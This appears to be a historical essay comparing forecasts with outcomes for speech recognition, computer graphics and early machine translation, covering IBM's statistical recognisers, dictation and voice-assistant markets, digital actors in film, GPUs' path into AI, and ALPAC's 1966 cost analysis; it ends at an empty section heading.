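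Correction time determines whether dictation is worth using. A 300-word letter dictated at 150 words a minute takes two minutes. If 5 per cent of the words are wrong and each error takes ten seconds to fix, corrections add two and a half minutes, and the overall speed falls to 67 words a minute. If 15 per cent are wrong, corrections add seven and a half minutes and the speed falls to 32 words a minute, which many typists can beat.

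Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, built a model of this kind from typical entry speeds, error rates and correction times. In *Research Challenges in the Automation of Spoken Language Interaction* (2005), he wrote that errors had to fall to a fifth of their existing level before recognition of any speaker's voice could compete with the alternatives. At the commonly quoted improvement of 10 per cent a year, that would take about fifteen years. Moore distrusted that rate because it also implied that machines had mastered spelled-out letters by 1995, which they had not.

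Error rates from different tests are hard to compare. In 1989, 1,000-word systems still got 5 to 10 per cent of words wrong, according to *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems* by Makhoul, Jelinek and colleagues. Harpy had managed 3 per cent in 1976. But the newer tests had a perplexity of 60, meaning that predicting the next word was about as hard as choosing among 60 equally likely words. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalled a perplexity of only about 2 for the 1970s tests, though he called them by the name of a later task. Harpy had also been tuned to its speakers' voices.

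### How a statistical recogniser chooses words

IBM set up its own continuous-speech group in 1972. By Jelinek's account, the company worried that computers would soon be powerful enough for every customer's needs and that its sales would dry up, and somebody pointed out that speech recognition would need a lot of computing power.

Jelinek's group treated speech recognition as a probability problem. Given a sound recording A, the program looks for the most probable word sequence W. By Bayes' rule, that is the W that maximizes P(A|W) × P(W). The acoustic model estimates the first term, the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The language model estimates the second, the probability that someone would say those words at all.

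A hidden Markov model supplies the acoustic term. It represents a word as a chain of states that correspond roughly to its successive sounds. At each step, typically a hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and each state has its own probabilities of producing different sounds. When someone speaks slowly, the model stays in some states for longer. The states are called hidden because the program can observe only the sounds. The program multiplies the probabilities along the possible paths through the states and uses the most probable path to score the word. A training program adjusts the probabilities to fit recorded speech.

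An n-gram model supplies the language term by counting short runs of words in a large body of text. IBM used trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it. The model has to resolve ambiguities such as whether someone said "till Bob rings" or "till Bob brings", an example from *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues. Suppose "till Bob" occurs 50 times in the text, followed 4 times by "rings" and never by "brings". The raw trigram estimates are then 4/50, or 0.08, for "rings" and zero for "brings".

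A zero probability would prevent the program from ever printing "till Bob brings", even when someone said it, so IBM mixed in estimates from shorter runs of words. For example, the trigram estimate might have a weight of 0.6, the two-word estimate 0.3 and the single-word estimate 0.1. If "rings" follows "Bob" 3 per cent of the time and "brings" does so 1 per cent of the time, and both words are rare overall, the mixed probabilities are about 0.057 and 0.003. The language model then favours "rings" by 19 to 1, so the program prints "rings" even if the sound fits "brings" ten times better.

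Linguists knew that no human language works this way, and *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012) quotes Noam Chomsky's 1969 verdict that the probability of a sentence was "an entirely useless" notion. But the method needed only a usable approximation. Jelinek's group had at first expected to use grammar, but the linguist in the group who promised to "just make a little grammar" never produced one.

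Two Carnegie Mellon students, James and Janet Baker, had independently applied hidden Markov models to speech in a system called Dragon, and they joined IBM after finishing their doctorates. At first, an IBM mainframe needed about an hour to decode one sentence. By 1984, the group's Tangora system could take dictation in roughly real time with a 5,000-word vocabulary, if the user paused between words and had trained it on their own voice.

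The statistical approach also addressed Pierce's complaint about experiments. In 1986 Charles Wayne at DARPA began giving competing groups the same training recordings, the same test and the same automatic scoring. Some researchers said it felt like going back to kindergarten. But funders could now see steady progress without waiting for a popular product, and Liberman credits the method with letting many small improvements accumulate over decades. The National Academies also note that critics thought the annual contests narrowed the range of ideas people tried.

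### Dictation software and Lernout & Hauspie

In 1976, Raj Reddy predicted that a $20,000 system for connected speech would be possible within ten years, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). The 1989 white paper forecast that large-vocabulary recognition of continuous speech would enter some everyday applications within a decade. It also suggested that spoken-language systems could take "a dominant share of the information processing industry into the next century".

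The technical forecasts were fairly accurate. In 1982 the Bakers founded Dragon Systems, which aimed at each stage to make the best recogniser that would run in real time on an ordinary desktop computer. Its 1990 dictation program handled 30,000 words but required pauses between words, and sold mainly to disabled users. In 1997 Dragon launched NaturallySpeaking, which took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. It cost $695 and ran on a good home computer, so the system Reddy had forecast arrived eleven years late, at a small fraction of the price he had predicted. IBM released a rival, ViaVoice, within weeks.

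Speech recognition sales fell well short of forecasts. The National Academies had repeated analysts' prediction of a $4 billion world market by 2001. The two companies sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of 1997, but 75,000 copies would have brought in only about $52 million even at Dragon's full launch price. In 2001, Nuance and SpeechWorks, the two leading American suppliers of speech software for telephone lines, had combined revenue of under $100 million. Larger companies did not report their speech sales separately, but nothing suggests that those sales came close to making up the difference.

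By 1998 many people regarded speech recognition as "largely solved", according to *Twenty-Five Years of Evolution* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2023). But *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (Price, 1998) reported that recognisers still performed well below people and that even slight noise could severely degrade their performance. *Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, 2000) observed that recognisers had reached high-street shops while the understanding of speech was still "an elusive goal".

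The Belgian company Lernout & Hauspie attracted the most money. Microsoft invested in it, its market value approached $10 billion in March 2000, and that year it bought Dragon Systems for about $580 million in its own shares. In August the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the company's supposed Korean customers did no business with it. Auditors found that it had invented much of its revenue, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in November. The shares held by Dragon's founders, the Bakers, became worthless. ScanSoft, an American software company, bought most of Lernout & Hauspie's speech technology in 2001 for about $40 million.

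The fraud worked only while its sales figures seemed plausible, so the collapse shows how much demand for speech products investors were ready to believe in. It is weak evidence about the software, which kept selling. ScanSoft later merged with Nuance and took its name, and Microsoft bought the combined company in 2022 for $19.7 billion including debt. By then Nuance earned most of its money in health care, where many doctors dictate their notes. Its annual revenue was about $1.4 billion, roughly a third of what analysts had predicted for the whole market twenty years earlier.

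### Siri, Alexa and voice shopping

Apple introduced Siri on the iPhone in October 2011. It could set reminders, send messages and answer some factual questions. Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a Senate committee that Siri was a significant competitor to Google search, and cited commentators who had called it a "Google killer". He was answering questions about Google's monopoly, so he had good reason to emphasize the strength of a rival. Google's search advertising revenue reached $198 billion in 2024.

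Recognition itself improved a great deal in these years. From about 2010, neural networks replaced the older way of modelling sounds. Large systems trained on a few hundred hours of speech in 1998. Yu and colleagues report that 100,000 hours is now common and that some groups use more than a million. By 2017 Microsoft and IBM had cut the word error rate on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations to between 5 and 6 per cent, close to that of professional transcribers.

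Forecasters then assumed that people would do by voice what they did on screens. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, predicted in 2014 that within five years at least half of searches would use speech or images. Marketers turned this into a claim that half of all searches would be spoken by 2020. Google said in 2016 that about a fifth of American searches in its mobile app were spoken. No evidence has appeared that voice ever reached half of all searches.

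In 2014 Amazon began selling the Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa. In 2017 the bank RBC Capital Markets forecast that Alexa could bring Amazon $10 billion a year by 2020. The consultancy OC&C forecast in 2018 that voice shopping would grow from $2 billion a year to $40 billion by 2022. That summer, the news site The Information reported that only about 2 per cent of people with Alexa devices had bought anything by voice that year, and that most of those buyers hadn't done so again. Amazon disputed the figures but did not publish its own.

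Amazon had sold more than 500 million Alexa devices by 2023, and surveys find that about a third of Americans have a smart speaker at home. Amazon priced the devices at or near cost and expected to profit from what owners would buy later, but owners mostly asked for music, timers and the weather. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which also includes Kindles, Fire TV and other products, lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021.

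Voice shopping would have failed even with better speech recognition, because a shopper can scan twenty products on a screen in seconds, while a loudspeaker has to read them out one at a time. Researchers had noticed this problem early. Huang and colleagues describe a 2001 Microsoft prototype that took spoken requests and replied on a screen, because people found that more natural. Siri and Alexa also matched most requests to a limited set of functions, so they could transcribe a sentence perfectly and still fail to act on it.

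Large language models have removed much of that second limit. In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, which uses them to hold longer conversations and carry out tasks in several steps. Amazon opened it to all American customers in February 2026. It costs $19.99 a month but is free for Amazon Prime members, so outsiders can't easily tell how much anyone would pay for it. Apple postponed a similar overhaul of Siri in 2025 and said in January 2026 that it would build the new version on Google's Gemini models.

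Some forecasts have come true late. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use translating telephones by 2009, but it was August 2025 when Google released a phone that translates calls using an imitation of the speaker's voice. Kurzweil also expected people to create most text by dictation by 2009, but in 2026 they still type most of it.

### Uses that lasted

Speech recognition succeeded in less conspicuous uses than dictation for everyone and shopping by voice, which are the main grounds for calling it a failure. Some of the successful uses needed very little technology. In 1992 AT&T introduced a telephone system that recognised five phrases, such as "collect" and "calling card", and it later handled more than a billion calls a year. In two textile factories in the 1980s, inspectors named defects aloud from lists of a few dozen words and worked at least 25 per cent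 faster than when they keyed in codes. The stockbroker Charles Schwab used a system that recognised the names of 13,000 securities to give share quotes by telephone.

Call centres made the least popular use of speech recognition. Companies installed speech menus to save on staff, and callers often had no choice about using them. The menus did save companies money, but part of the burden moved to customers, who spent longer on the telephone, and company accounts don't include their time.

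Speech recognition changed captioning more thoroughly. In the early 2000s British broadcasters began subtitling live television through "respeaking", in which a trained person repeats the programme's dialogue clearly into recognition software. YouTube had put automatic captions on a billion videos by 2017, far more than people could have captioned by hand, and phones can now caption almost any sound they play. Deaf viewers gained access to material that nobody would have paid to transcribe. People who cannot use a keyboard gained even more from dictation software, and were already buying it when users still had to pause after every word.

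Medicine is probably the largest professional market for speech recognition. Hospitals first used it to replace typists, and since about 2023 they have been buying "ambient scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated spending on them at $600 million in 2025, more than twice the year before. Microsoft reported that its products had documented 21 million patient visits in the last quarter of 2025. Both figures show adoption, but neither measures how much time the tools saved.

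Revenue understates the value of a technology whose price has collapsed. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio, free of charge, and soon offered it as an online service for 0.6 cents a minute. Human transcribers commonly charge more than a dollar a minute. A company that can accept the machine's errors would cut its bill for transcribing 10,000 hours of recordings from at least $600,000 to $3,600, and only the $3,600 would count towards the speech industry's revenue.

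Speech recognition altered several occupations and made some services available to people who had gone without them. It was not a failure, but even on a generous estimate its effects did not extend across much of the economy, and it fell far short of the dominant share of the information industry imagined in the 1989 white paper.

### From speech research to language models

Speech research also had benefits outside its own field. The systems behind today's chatbots are language models, a term that comes from Jelinek's group at IBM. A trigram model estimates the probability of the next word from the previous two. A large language model estimates the probability of the next token (a word or part of one) from a context that can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The basic training task is the same, and developers still measure how well a model does it using perplexity, another term from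 Jelinek's group.

In 1988 IBM's researchers applied the statistical method to machine translation, training it on the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues replaced the table of counts with a neural network, which can learn that similar words occur in similar places. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues showed that a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier words, lowered the error rate of speech recognisers. Researchers were therefore still testing neural language models on speech recognition eight years before OpenAI released its first GPT.

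Other essential parts came from outside speech research. Claude Shannon described predicting words from short sequences in 1948, before anyone used the method to recognise speech. Google researchers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the network design that current models use, in 2017. It does not use the hidden Markov model, which was central to the classic recognisers. Graphics chips and text from the web made training at the present scale possible.

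Speech recognition directly gave large language models their prediction task, their vocabulary and the practice of scoring rival systems on shared tests, but it contributed only indirectly to their machinery. Researchers might well have reached large language models without it, since Shannon's idea was in print and translation offered another reason to pursue it. But speech recognition kept DARPA and IBM funding statistical work on language when most linguists thought it pointless. None of the market forecasts for dictation software included the value of that work.

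## Computer graphics from 1963 to today

Computer graphics began as a quicker way to give a computer information. In the early 1960s people typed their instructions. Ivan Sutherland, a doctoral student at MIT, compared this to writing letters to a machine instead of conferring with it. His program Sketchpad let the user change a drawing on a screen with a light pen, push buttons and knobs.

### From Sketchpad to *Toy Story*

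*Sketchpad* (Sutherland, 1963) explains the program through an example, drawing a pattern of hexagons. The user sketches a rough six-sided figure, moves its corners onto a circle and asks for equal sides. The program then calculates positions that satisfy these conditions, producing a regular hexagon. The user deletes the circle and joins copies of the hexagon at the corners. Because each copy refers to one master drawing, replacing the master with a semicircle turns the whole pattern into fish scales.

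Sutherland listed four uses. Engineers could store and update drawings, watch how the parts of a mechanism move together, feed circuit diagrams to simulation programs, and produce drawings with huge numbers of similar parts. Computer-aided design later fulfilled all four of these modest predictions.

Computer graphics reached the film industry through Sutherland's students. He taught at the University of Utah, where his student Edwin Catmull made a short film of a computer-generated hand in 1972. From about 1974, Catmull, Alvy Ray Smith and their colleagues wanted to make a feature film by computer. They worked for the New York Institute of Technology and then for the director George Lucas, and in 1986 Steve Jobs financed them as a separate company, Pixar, which lost money for years. *Toy Story*, the first fully computer-animated feature, opened in November 1995. It cost about $30 million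 to make and sold more than $350 million in tickets.

Smith (2002) wrote in *The Reality of Simulated Actors* that the project took 20 years, far longer than the group had first guessed, and that the result was still a cartoon.

### Why realism cost so much

Animators build each object from polygons, which are small flat shapes joined at their edges. A program works out where every polygon falls on the screen, finds the nearest surface at each pixel (a single dot of the picture), and calculates the pixel's colour from the lights and the material. On a plain matt surface, brightness varies with the cosine of the angle at which the light arrives, so light tilted 60 degrees from head-on gives half the full brightness. Skin is much harder to render than plastic because some of the light enters it, scatters, picks up colour from the blood and comes out somewhere else, which made plastic toys a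 sensible subject for a first computer-animated film.

A frame of *Toy Story* took an average of seven hours to compute, by Smith's figures. An 80-minute film at 24 frames a second has 115,200 frames, so computing the whole film on a single processor would have taken about 92 years.

Faster computers did not reduce rendering time much. *Toy Story 2*, which Smith placed four years later, still needed about five hours a frame. By his rule of thumb, computers improve tenfold every five years, or 6.3-fold in four. Each frame of the sequel therefore took about 4.5 times as much computation, and the studio had used most of the gain to make richer pictures.

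Smith's group thought a still frame would need 80 million polygons before audiences stopped questioning whether it was real. A human character also has to move convincingly. Woody, the toy cowboy in *Toy Story*, had about 100 facial controls, and a human character in the sequel had about 1,000. Smith thought a realistic actor's face might need tens of thousands, far too many for an animator to set one by one. He estimated that film-makers needed 10,000 times the computing power that a film budget then bought. At a tenfold increase every five years, that would take 20 years.

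### *Final Fantasy* and the digital actor

People were already predicting digital actors, or "synthespians", in the 1990s. The Christian Science Monitor's *A star is ... generated* reported in February 1999 that directors were creating crowds by computer and that the Screen Actors Guild was concerned. In July 2001 the Japanese games company Square released *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, the first feature film with a full cast of realistic computer-generated people. Square hoped that its heroine, Aki Ross, would appear in other films.

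*Virtual You*, a 2001 article by Lemley in the magazine Discover, reports that 200 people spent four years making the cast. Sixteen cameras recorded the movements of performers in suits covered with reflective balls, but animators shaped faces and hands frame by frame, and Aki still needed a human voice. She consisted of several million polygons, compared with about 1,000 for a typical character in a PlayStation 2 game, and had more than 100 separately adjustable clumps of hair.

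Lemley judged the characters about 95 per cent of the way to perfection. Hoyt Yeatman, a senior effects supervisor at Disney, told him that within a year audiences would not be able to tell a digital person from a real one in the same shot. Lemley expected studios to bring back dead stars, and he expected digital people to "colonize the Internet" as companions and company spokesmen. Hill (2026) recalled in *25 Years Ago, The Spirits Within Banked On The Wrong Gimmick* that Time magazine thought people would remember the film as "the moment true CG actors were born".

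The Irish Examiner's *‘Digital actors could replace Hollywood stars', says Hanks* quoted Tom Hanks as saying he was "very troubled" by the technology and "not sure what actors can do about it". It also quoted two directors who disagreed. Steven Spielberg called it "a non-issue". George Lucas, who believed he had used more digital characters than anyone else, said that creating a human one by computer "just doesn't work", and he was right for many years.

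Square had projected a profit of $5.8 million for the financial year. After the film's release, Screen Daily reported that the company now expected a net loss of $83 million and had announced it was leaving the film business. The film had a production budget of $137 million and sold $85 million in tickets worldwide, according to The Numbers' *Final Fantasy*. Cinemas typically keep about half of ticket sales, so the film probably returned less than a third of its production cost, not counting advertising. Square's film studio made one more short, for the *Matrix* series. According to Plex, the studio then became part of the division that makes video sequences for the company's games.

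The failure is poor evidence about whether audiences would accept digital actors. Hill blames a dull script and a setting that had little to do with the games, and either could have made a film with a human cast fail. The budget is better evidence against digital actors. Newspapers had described them as cheaper than stars, but Square paid for hundreds of specialists as well as well-known voice actors. No studio could save money that way in 2001, however good the pictures looked.

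Hanks soon used the technology himself. The Independent described how he played five digital characters in *The Polar Express* (2004) through performance capture, which records an actor's movements and applies them to a computer model.

### Scoring Smith's forecast

In March 2002, less than a year after *Final Fantasy*, Smith predicted that film-makers would produce the first completely digital "live-action" film with realistic people within 20 years. The test was a feature in which a computer image completely replaced a lead actor's appearance, with comparable screen time, dialogue and close-ups. At least one accomplished human actor would drive the image and its voice. Smith expected shorter digital cameos to come first, and did not expect machines to replace acting itself "in any known timeframe".

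The cameos came as he expected. A digital Carrie Fisher appeared in *Rogue One* (2016) and a digital Sean Young in *Blade Runner 2049* (2017). Below the Line mentions both as forerunners of *Gemini Man* (2019).

*Gemini Man* comes closest to Smith's test. Will Smith plays both an ageing assassin and his 23-year-old clone, Junior. The Los Angeles Times' *How the 'Gemini Man' visual effects team created a young Will Smith* (2019) reported that about 500 effects artists worked on the film for more than two years. The crew in effect shot it twice, first with Will Smith as the older man and then with him as Junior on a performance-capture stage. The effects company Weta built Junior's head from scratch, down to the pores, the two layers of each tooth and the melanin in the skin. In ordinary de-aging, artists instead smooth and slim an actor's filmed face, as they did for Robert De Niro in *The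 Irishman* the same year.

Junior is effectively the co-star, with long sequences and close-ups, according to StudioDaily (2019). Computer Graphics World's *Face-Lift* calls him "100 percent digital", which is a slight overstatement. Weta's supervisor told fxguide's *Face it Will* that when Junior was alone in a shot, the team could keep Will Smith's real body and replace only the head. Even so, this part of the forecast largely came true three years early. A human actor supplied the voice, face and movement. The success was only technical, because the film took about $173 million in ticket sales on a reported budget of $138 million, too little to cover its costs.

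Nobody had made a completely digital live-action film with realistic people by 2022. One candidate since then is *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, which opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. Generative AI produced every image in it, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). It is a collection of short stories, so no single character has a lead actor's screen time, and its producer is presenting it to cinemas as animation. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences ruled it ineligible for the animated feature Oscar because the Academy's rules define animation as a human craft.

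The same film raises the hardest question about Smith's forecast, which is whether acting is still entirely human. Human actors performed all the voices, but *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that the musician Grimes only recorded her character's lines, while AI generated the face and movements. For example, no actor or animator performed the character's glance at someone before she walks away.

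Smith had argued that machines could not act because nobody understood consciousness or emotion. But a program can produce a convincing expression without feeling anything. People had made the same mistake about chess. His prediction still holds for leading roles in commercially successful films, though not for the reason he gave.

Some producers want to go further. In July 2026, the makers of Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated performer, announced her first feature, according to ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026). The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* (2026) reported hostility to the trailer for a film starring Val Kilmer, who died in 2025. China's first fully AI-generated feature sold poorly despite 10,000 screenings on its opening day in October 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *China’s First Fully AI-Generated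 Film is Crashing and Burning* (2026).

Costs, however, have fallen a great deal since *Final Fantasy*. The director of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* said that about 31 people worked 60-hour weeks for a year, as Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) reported. That is at most about 95,000 hours, while Square's 200 people would have worked about 1.6 million hours over four years of ordinary weeks. The films are not equally demanding, but a seventeenfold difference removes much of the economic obstacle that digital performers faced in 2001.

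### Who earned money from visual effects

Digital effects helped to sell some of the most successful films ever made, but the companies that produced them often did badly. Studios usually take bids from several companies and pay the winner a fixed price. If the director wants a shot redone, the effects company may have to absorb the cost. Effects companies also have to follow tax subsidies from country to country, because studios send work wherever governments pay part of the bill. Profit margins of 5 per cent or less are common.

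Digital Domain, which had worked on *Titanic*, filed for bankruptcy in September 2012. Rhythm & Hues filed in February 2013, two weeks before its work on *Life of Pi* won an Oscar. In February 2025 the Technicolor group, owner of the large effects company MPC, collapsed, and thousands of people lost their jobs.

The occupation is also small. The United States has fewer than 100,000 special effects artists and animators, well under a tenth of 1 per cent of its workers. *The Limits of Disruption*, by Narayan, Nairn and colleagues, describes effects work as outsourced and project-based, with unpaid overtime and little union representation. It draws on interviews with practitioners and news coverage from the first half of 2025, and finds that effects companies used AI mainly for early ideas. For finished shots, studios needed software that always gives the same output from the same input, so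 that artists could revise one detail without changing the rest. Video generators have improved since then, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts* shows that a small team can now use them for finished images if it controls the whole production.

Video games became a far larger market than film effects. Players spend roughly $190 billion a year on them, several times what the world spends on cinema tickets. But that is only about 0.2 per cent of world output, so entertainment alone does not make graphics economically transformative.

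### Virtual reality

Sutherland also built an early head-mounted display in 1968, which changed the picture as the wearer's head moved. Commercial virtual reality failed in the 1990s, when headsets were crude and often made people sick. Interest returned after Facebook agreed to buy the headset maker Oculus for about $2 billion in 2014. In 2016 the bank Goldman Sachs forecast, in its main scenario, an $80 billion market for virtual and augmented reality by 2025. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2017 that he wanted a billion people in virtual reality, and in 2021 he renamed his company Meta after the "metaverse", a shared virtual world.

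Meta became the leading headset maker, yet its Reality Labs division had revenue of only about $2.2 billion in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue fell 6 per cent to $443 million because Meta sold fewer Quest headsets, and the division lost $4.13 billion, more than nine times its revenue, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put the division's total losses near $88 billion by the middle of the year. Some of that money went into smart glasses rather than virtual reality, and the glasses may yet do better.

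Meta plans to sell a $1,300 pair of virtual reality glasses in spring 2027 but has announced no new Quest. Despite better pictures, the main problem remains that a headset cuts its wearer off from the room, and most people have found little to do in one that they cannot do more comfortably on a phone or television. Pilots and surgeons do train in simulated environments, because practising on real aircraft and patients is expensive or dangerous.

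### Graphics in offices, factories and hospitals

The most widespread use of computer graphics is the ordinary computer or phone screen. *3.1.2 Sketchpad*, a chapter in a history of graphical interfaces, traces the idea of a window to Sutherland's program, which could zoom in on part of a drawing and cut off whatever lay outside the frame. Xerox researchers developed windows and icons in the 1970s, and Apple's Macintosh and Microsoft Windows brought them to a mass market. People no longer had to memorise typed commands, so billions who would never have learned them could use computers. Few people think of this as a triumph of computer graphics, because they now take it for granted.

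Computer-aided design followed Sutherland's list of uses closely. Boeing designed its 777 airliner, which entered service in 1995, entirely on computers and checked on screen whether the parts fitted together. No team could lay out a modern chip with billions of transistors by hand. The revenue of design software companies is small compared with the value of the aircraft, buildings and chips that engineers design with the software, and nobody knows how much worse or more expensive those would be without it.

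Sketchpad contributed less to medical imaging. A computed tomography (CT) scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles, and a computer calculates the density at each point inside the body. Doctors began using the method in 1971, and Americans now have about 93 million CT scans a year. Graphics researchers developed ways to display the results in three dimensions, but others developed the basic method. Pixar tried to sell hospitals an image-processing computer in the 1980s, but it sold fewer than 300 to all customers combined.

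### How game chips came to run AI

Drawing a three-dimensional scene consists largely of simple calculations that do not depend on each other, so a chip can do thousands of them at once. To move one point of a model, a program multiplies its coordinates by a grid of 16 numbers, called a matrix. A scene with a million points needs 16 million multiplications. The graphics processing unit (GPU) does this work in games.

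A neural network uses the same kind of arithmetic. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, so the layer requires a million multiplications. The outputs don't depend on each other, so a GPU can calculate them at the same time.

The circuits in early graphics chips could perform only a fixed set of drawing operations. According to *The History of AI Cuts Through Visual Computing* (Peddie, 2026), manufacturers made the chips programmable around 2001 so that game developers could write their own lighting effects. Scientists then ran simulations on them by writing the calculations as instructions for drawing pictures. In 2006 the chip company Nvidia introduced CUDA, which let programmers run general calculations directly on its graphics chips.

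In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming graphics cards (GPUs) to train AlexNet, a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. They entered it in a contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Researchers quickly adopted neural networks and GPUs. In the financial year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia's revenue was about $115 billion from data centres and $11 billion from games. Spending on AI data centres has grown since.

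Whether this makes graphics transformative depends on how much of AI's effect one credits to it. Gamers created a mass market that financed better parallel chips every year for more than a decade, which AI researchers could not have funded themselves. But Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed for neural networks, so Peddie's claim that every large language model depends on GPUs goes too far. Without games, somebody would probably have built suitable chips eventually, and AI would have arrived later and cost more. Graphics therefore deserves credit for the timing and cost of modern AI, a far larger effect than any it had in film. If AI raises output across the economy, part of that gain will be due to graphics.

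Hardly anyone predicted this. The forecasters of 2001 argued about actors while manufacturers were making graphics chips programmable to improve games. Peddie says each generation solved its own part of the problem, often without seeing where the work was leading. Nvidia's management did bet early on general computing, and its investors complained for years about the expense, but in 2006 the company was thinking mainly of scientific simulation.

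A few people predicted the software more accurately. In 2002 Smith, who had already seen prototypes, hoped for "solutions that bypass the old notions of building a model" and controlling it directly. The clearest forecast came from Matthew Brand, a researcher at Mitsubishi Electric, in a sidebar to Lemley's article on *Final Fantasy*. Brand had written a program that learned from video how a speaker's face moves, and he predicted that for total realism "learning will beat any artist in the long run".

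## Machine translation, expert systems and IBM Watson

Machine translation, expert systems and Watson had stated purposes from the start, unlike graphics chips, which hardly anyone expected to matter for artificial intelligence. American agencies wanted to read Russian science, the computer maker Digital Equipment wanted its orders to be correct, and IBM wanted to sell advice to hospitals. Because the sponsors had particular savings or sales in mind, it is easier to see where each plan went wrong.

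### The 1954 translation demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Georgetown University and IBM had prepared just over sixty sentences, most of them short statements about organic chemistry. The New York Times and other major papers put the story on their front pages the next day.

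The rules relied on code numbers in the dictionary. The Russian preposition *o*, for example, can mean "about" or "of". Its entry carried the code 141, which made the program check the previous word's entry and choose "about" if it found a 241 or "of" if it found a 242. The entry for *nauka* (science) carried 242, so the program translated *nauka o* as "science of". Other rules swapped two words, left one out or added one.

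Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who worked out the rules, chose the codes to fit the sentences. One verb was translated as "appears" or "constitutes" depending on a code attached to the word before it. The subject of "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry" is "science", but Garvin put the code on "compounds" because that word came before the verb. Hutchins calls this "a bit of trickery". None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause, and no word had more than two translations.

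The program in the demonstration really did produce the English, and with a larger dictionary it could have translated many more chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. But ordinary text uses a much wider range of patterns, and each ambiguous word multiplies the number of possible translations. If each word in a 15-word sentence has two possible translations, there are 32,768 combinations, without counting different word orders.

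Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation might well be a fact in important areas of several languages. An opinion article in The Wire overstates this as a prediction that translation programs would be "perfected" in that time. Dostert compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flight at Kitty Hawk, but he was much too optimistic about the work ahead. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is 80 times the demonstration's vocabulary with only about 17 times as many rules.

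### ALPAC's cost comparison

In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations cost more than ordinary ones. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) printed samples of four systems' translations of a Russian article about space biology. One system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". Another left the reader to choose a preposition from "on/in/at/to". The sentences from 1954 were easier to read than any of these, and ALPAC called such early samples "deceptively encouraging".

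Hutchins (1996) argues in *ALPAC* that it was unfair to compare general systems, some of them still experimental, with a program built for a fixed list of sentences. That is a fair defence of the researchers, but the comparison was right for a buyer, because analysts couldn't choose which sentences Soviet scientists wrote.

The committee also compared costs.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words |
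|---|---|
| Government's own translators | $40 |
| Machine output corrected by people | $36 |
| Translators under contract | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 |

The last of these was a government service that paid specialists to translate part-time at home. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words (1,000 Russian words become about 1,350 in English). It guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force's machine system took an average of 109 days to deliver a document.

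Uncorrected machine output cost only $7.63, but it took longer to read. The committee assumed that 1,000 words took 0.16 hours instead of 0.08 and that a reader's time cost $10 an hour. With N readers, the saving over the home translators was therefore

21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08) = 13.97 − 0.80N dollars.

With one reader, the machine saved $13.17 per 1,000 words. The saving fell to 37 cents with 17 readers and became a loss of 43 cents with 18. One agency distributed most of its translations in 175 copies, and with 175 readers the loss would have been about $126. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that the committee thought only a substantial, proven saving could justify giving people unedited output.

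This calculation is less reliable than it looks because it counts every copy as a reader. If only one copy in ten was read through, the machine would have roughly broken even. If the comparison is with contract translators at $33, the break-even point rises to about 32 readers. The doubled reading time came from the committee's own experiment. Another study it cited found that readers were only 21 per cent slower but understood 25 to 29 per cent less.

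The committee's much better argument was that the translation market was small. It estimated that the United States spent about $22 million a year on translation and that fewer than 5,000 people did the work. In Washington, about 500 translators were looking for jobs and there were no vacancies. Perfect, free machine translation would have saved about 0.003 per cent of American output. The committee calculated that the government had already spent $20 million on research, though Hutchins thinks $12 million to $13 million is closer.

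But those figures covered only the translation that people were already paying for. One government programme that gave translations away received five times as many requests as it could meet, which ALPAC dismissed by saying that "the demand for almost any free commodity is insatiable". Hutchins also faults the committee for considering only American government needs and ignoring commerce.

The committee's practical advice was good. It praised a German military agency that gave translators a computer-made glossary for each text. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66 per cent longer on average. An office in Luxembourg had a computer find the old sentences that best matched the one a translator was working on. Commercial translation-memory programs later used the same idea, and many professional translators came to depend on them.

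### How machine translation came back

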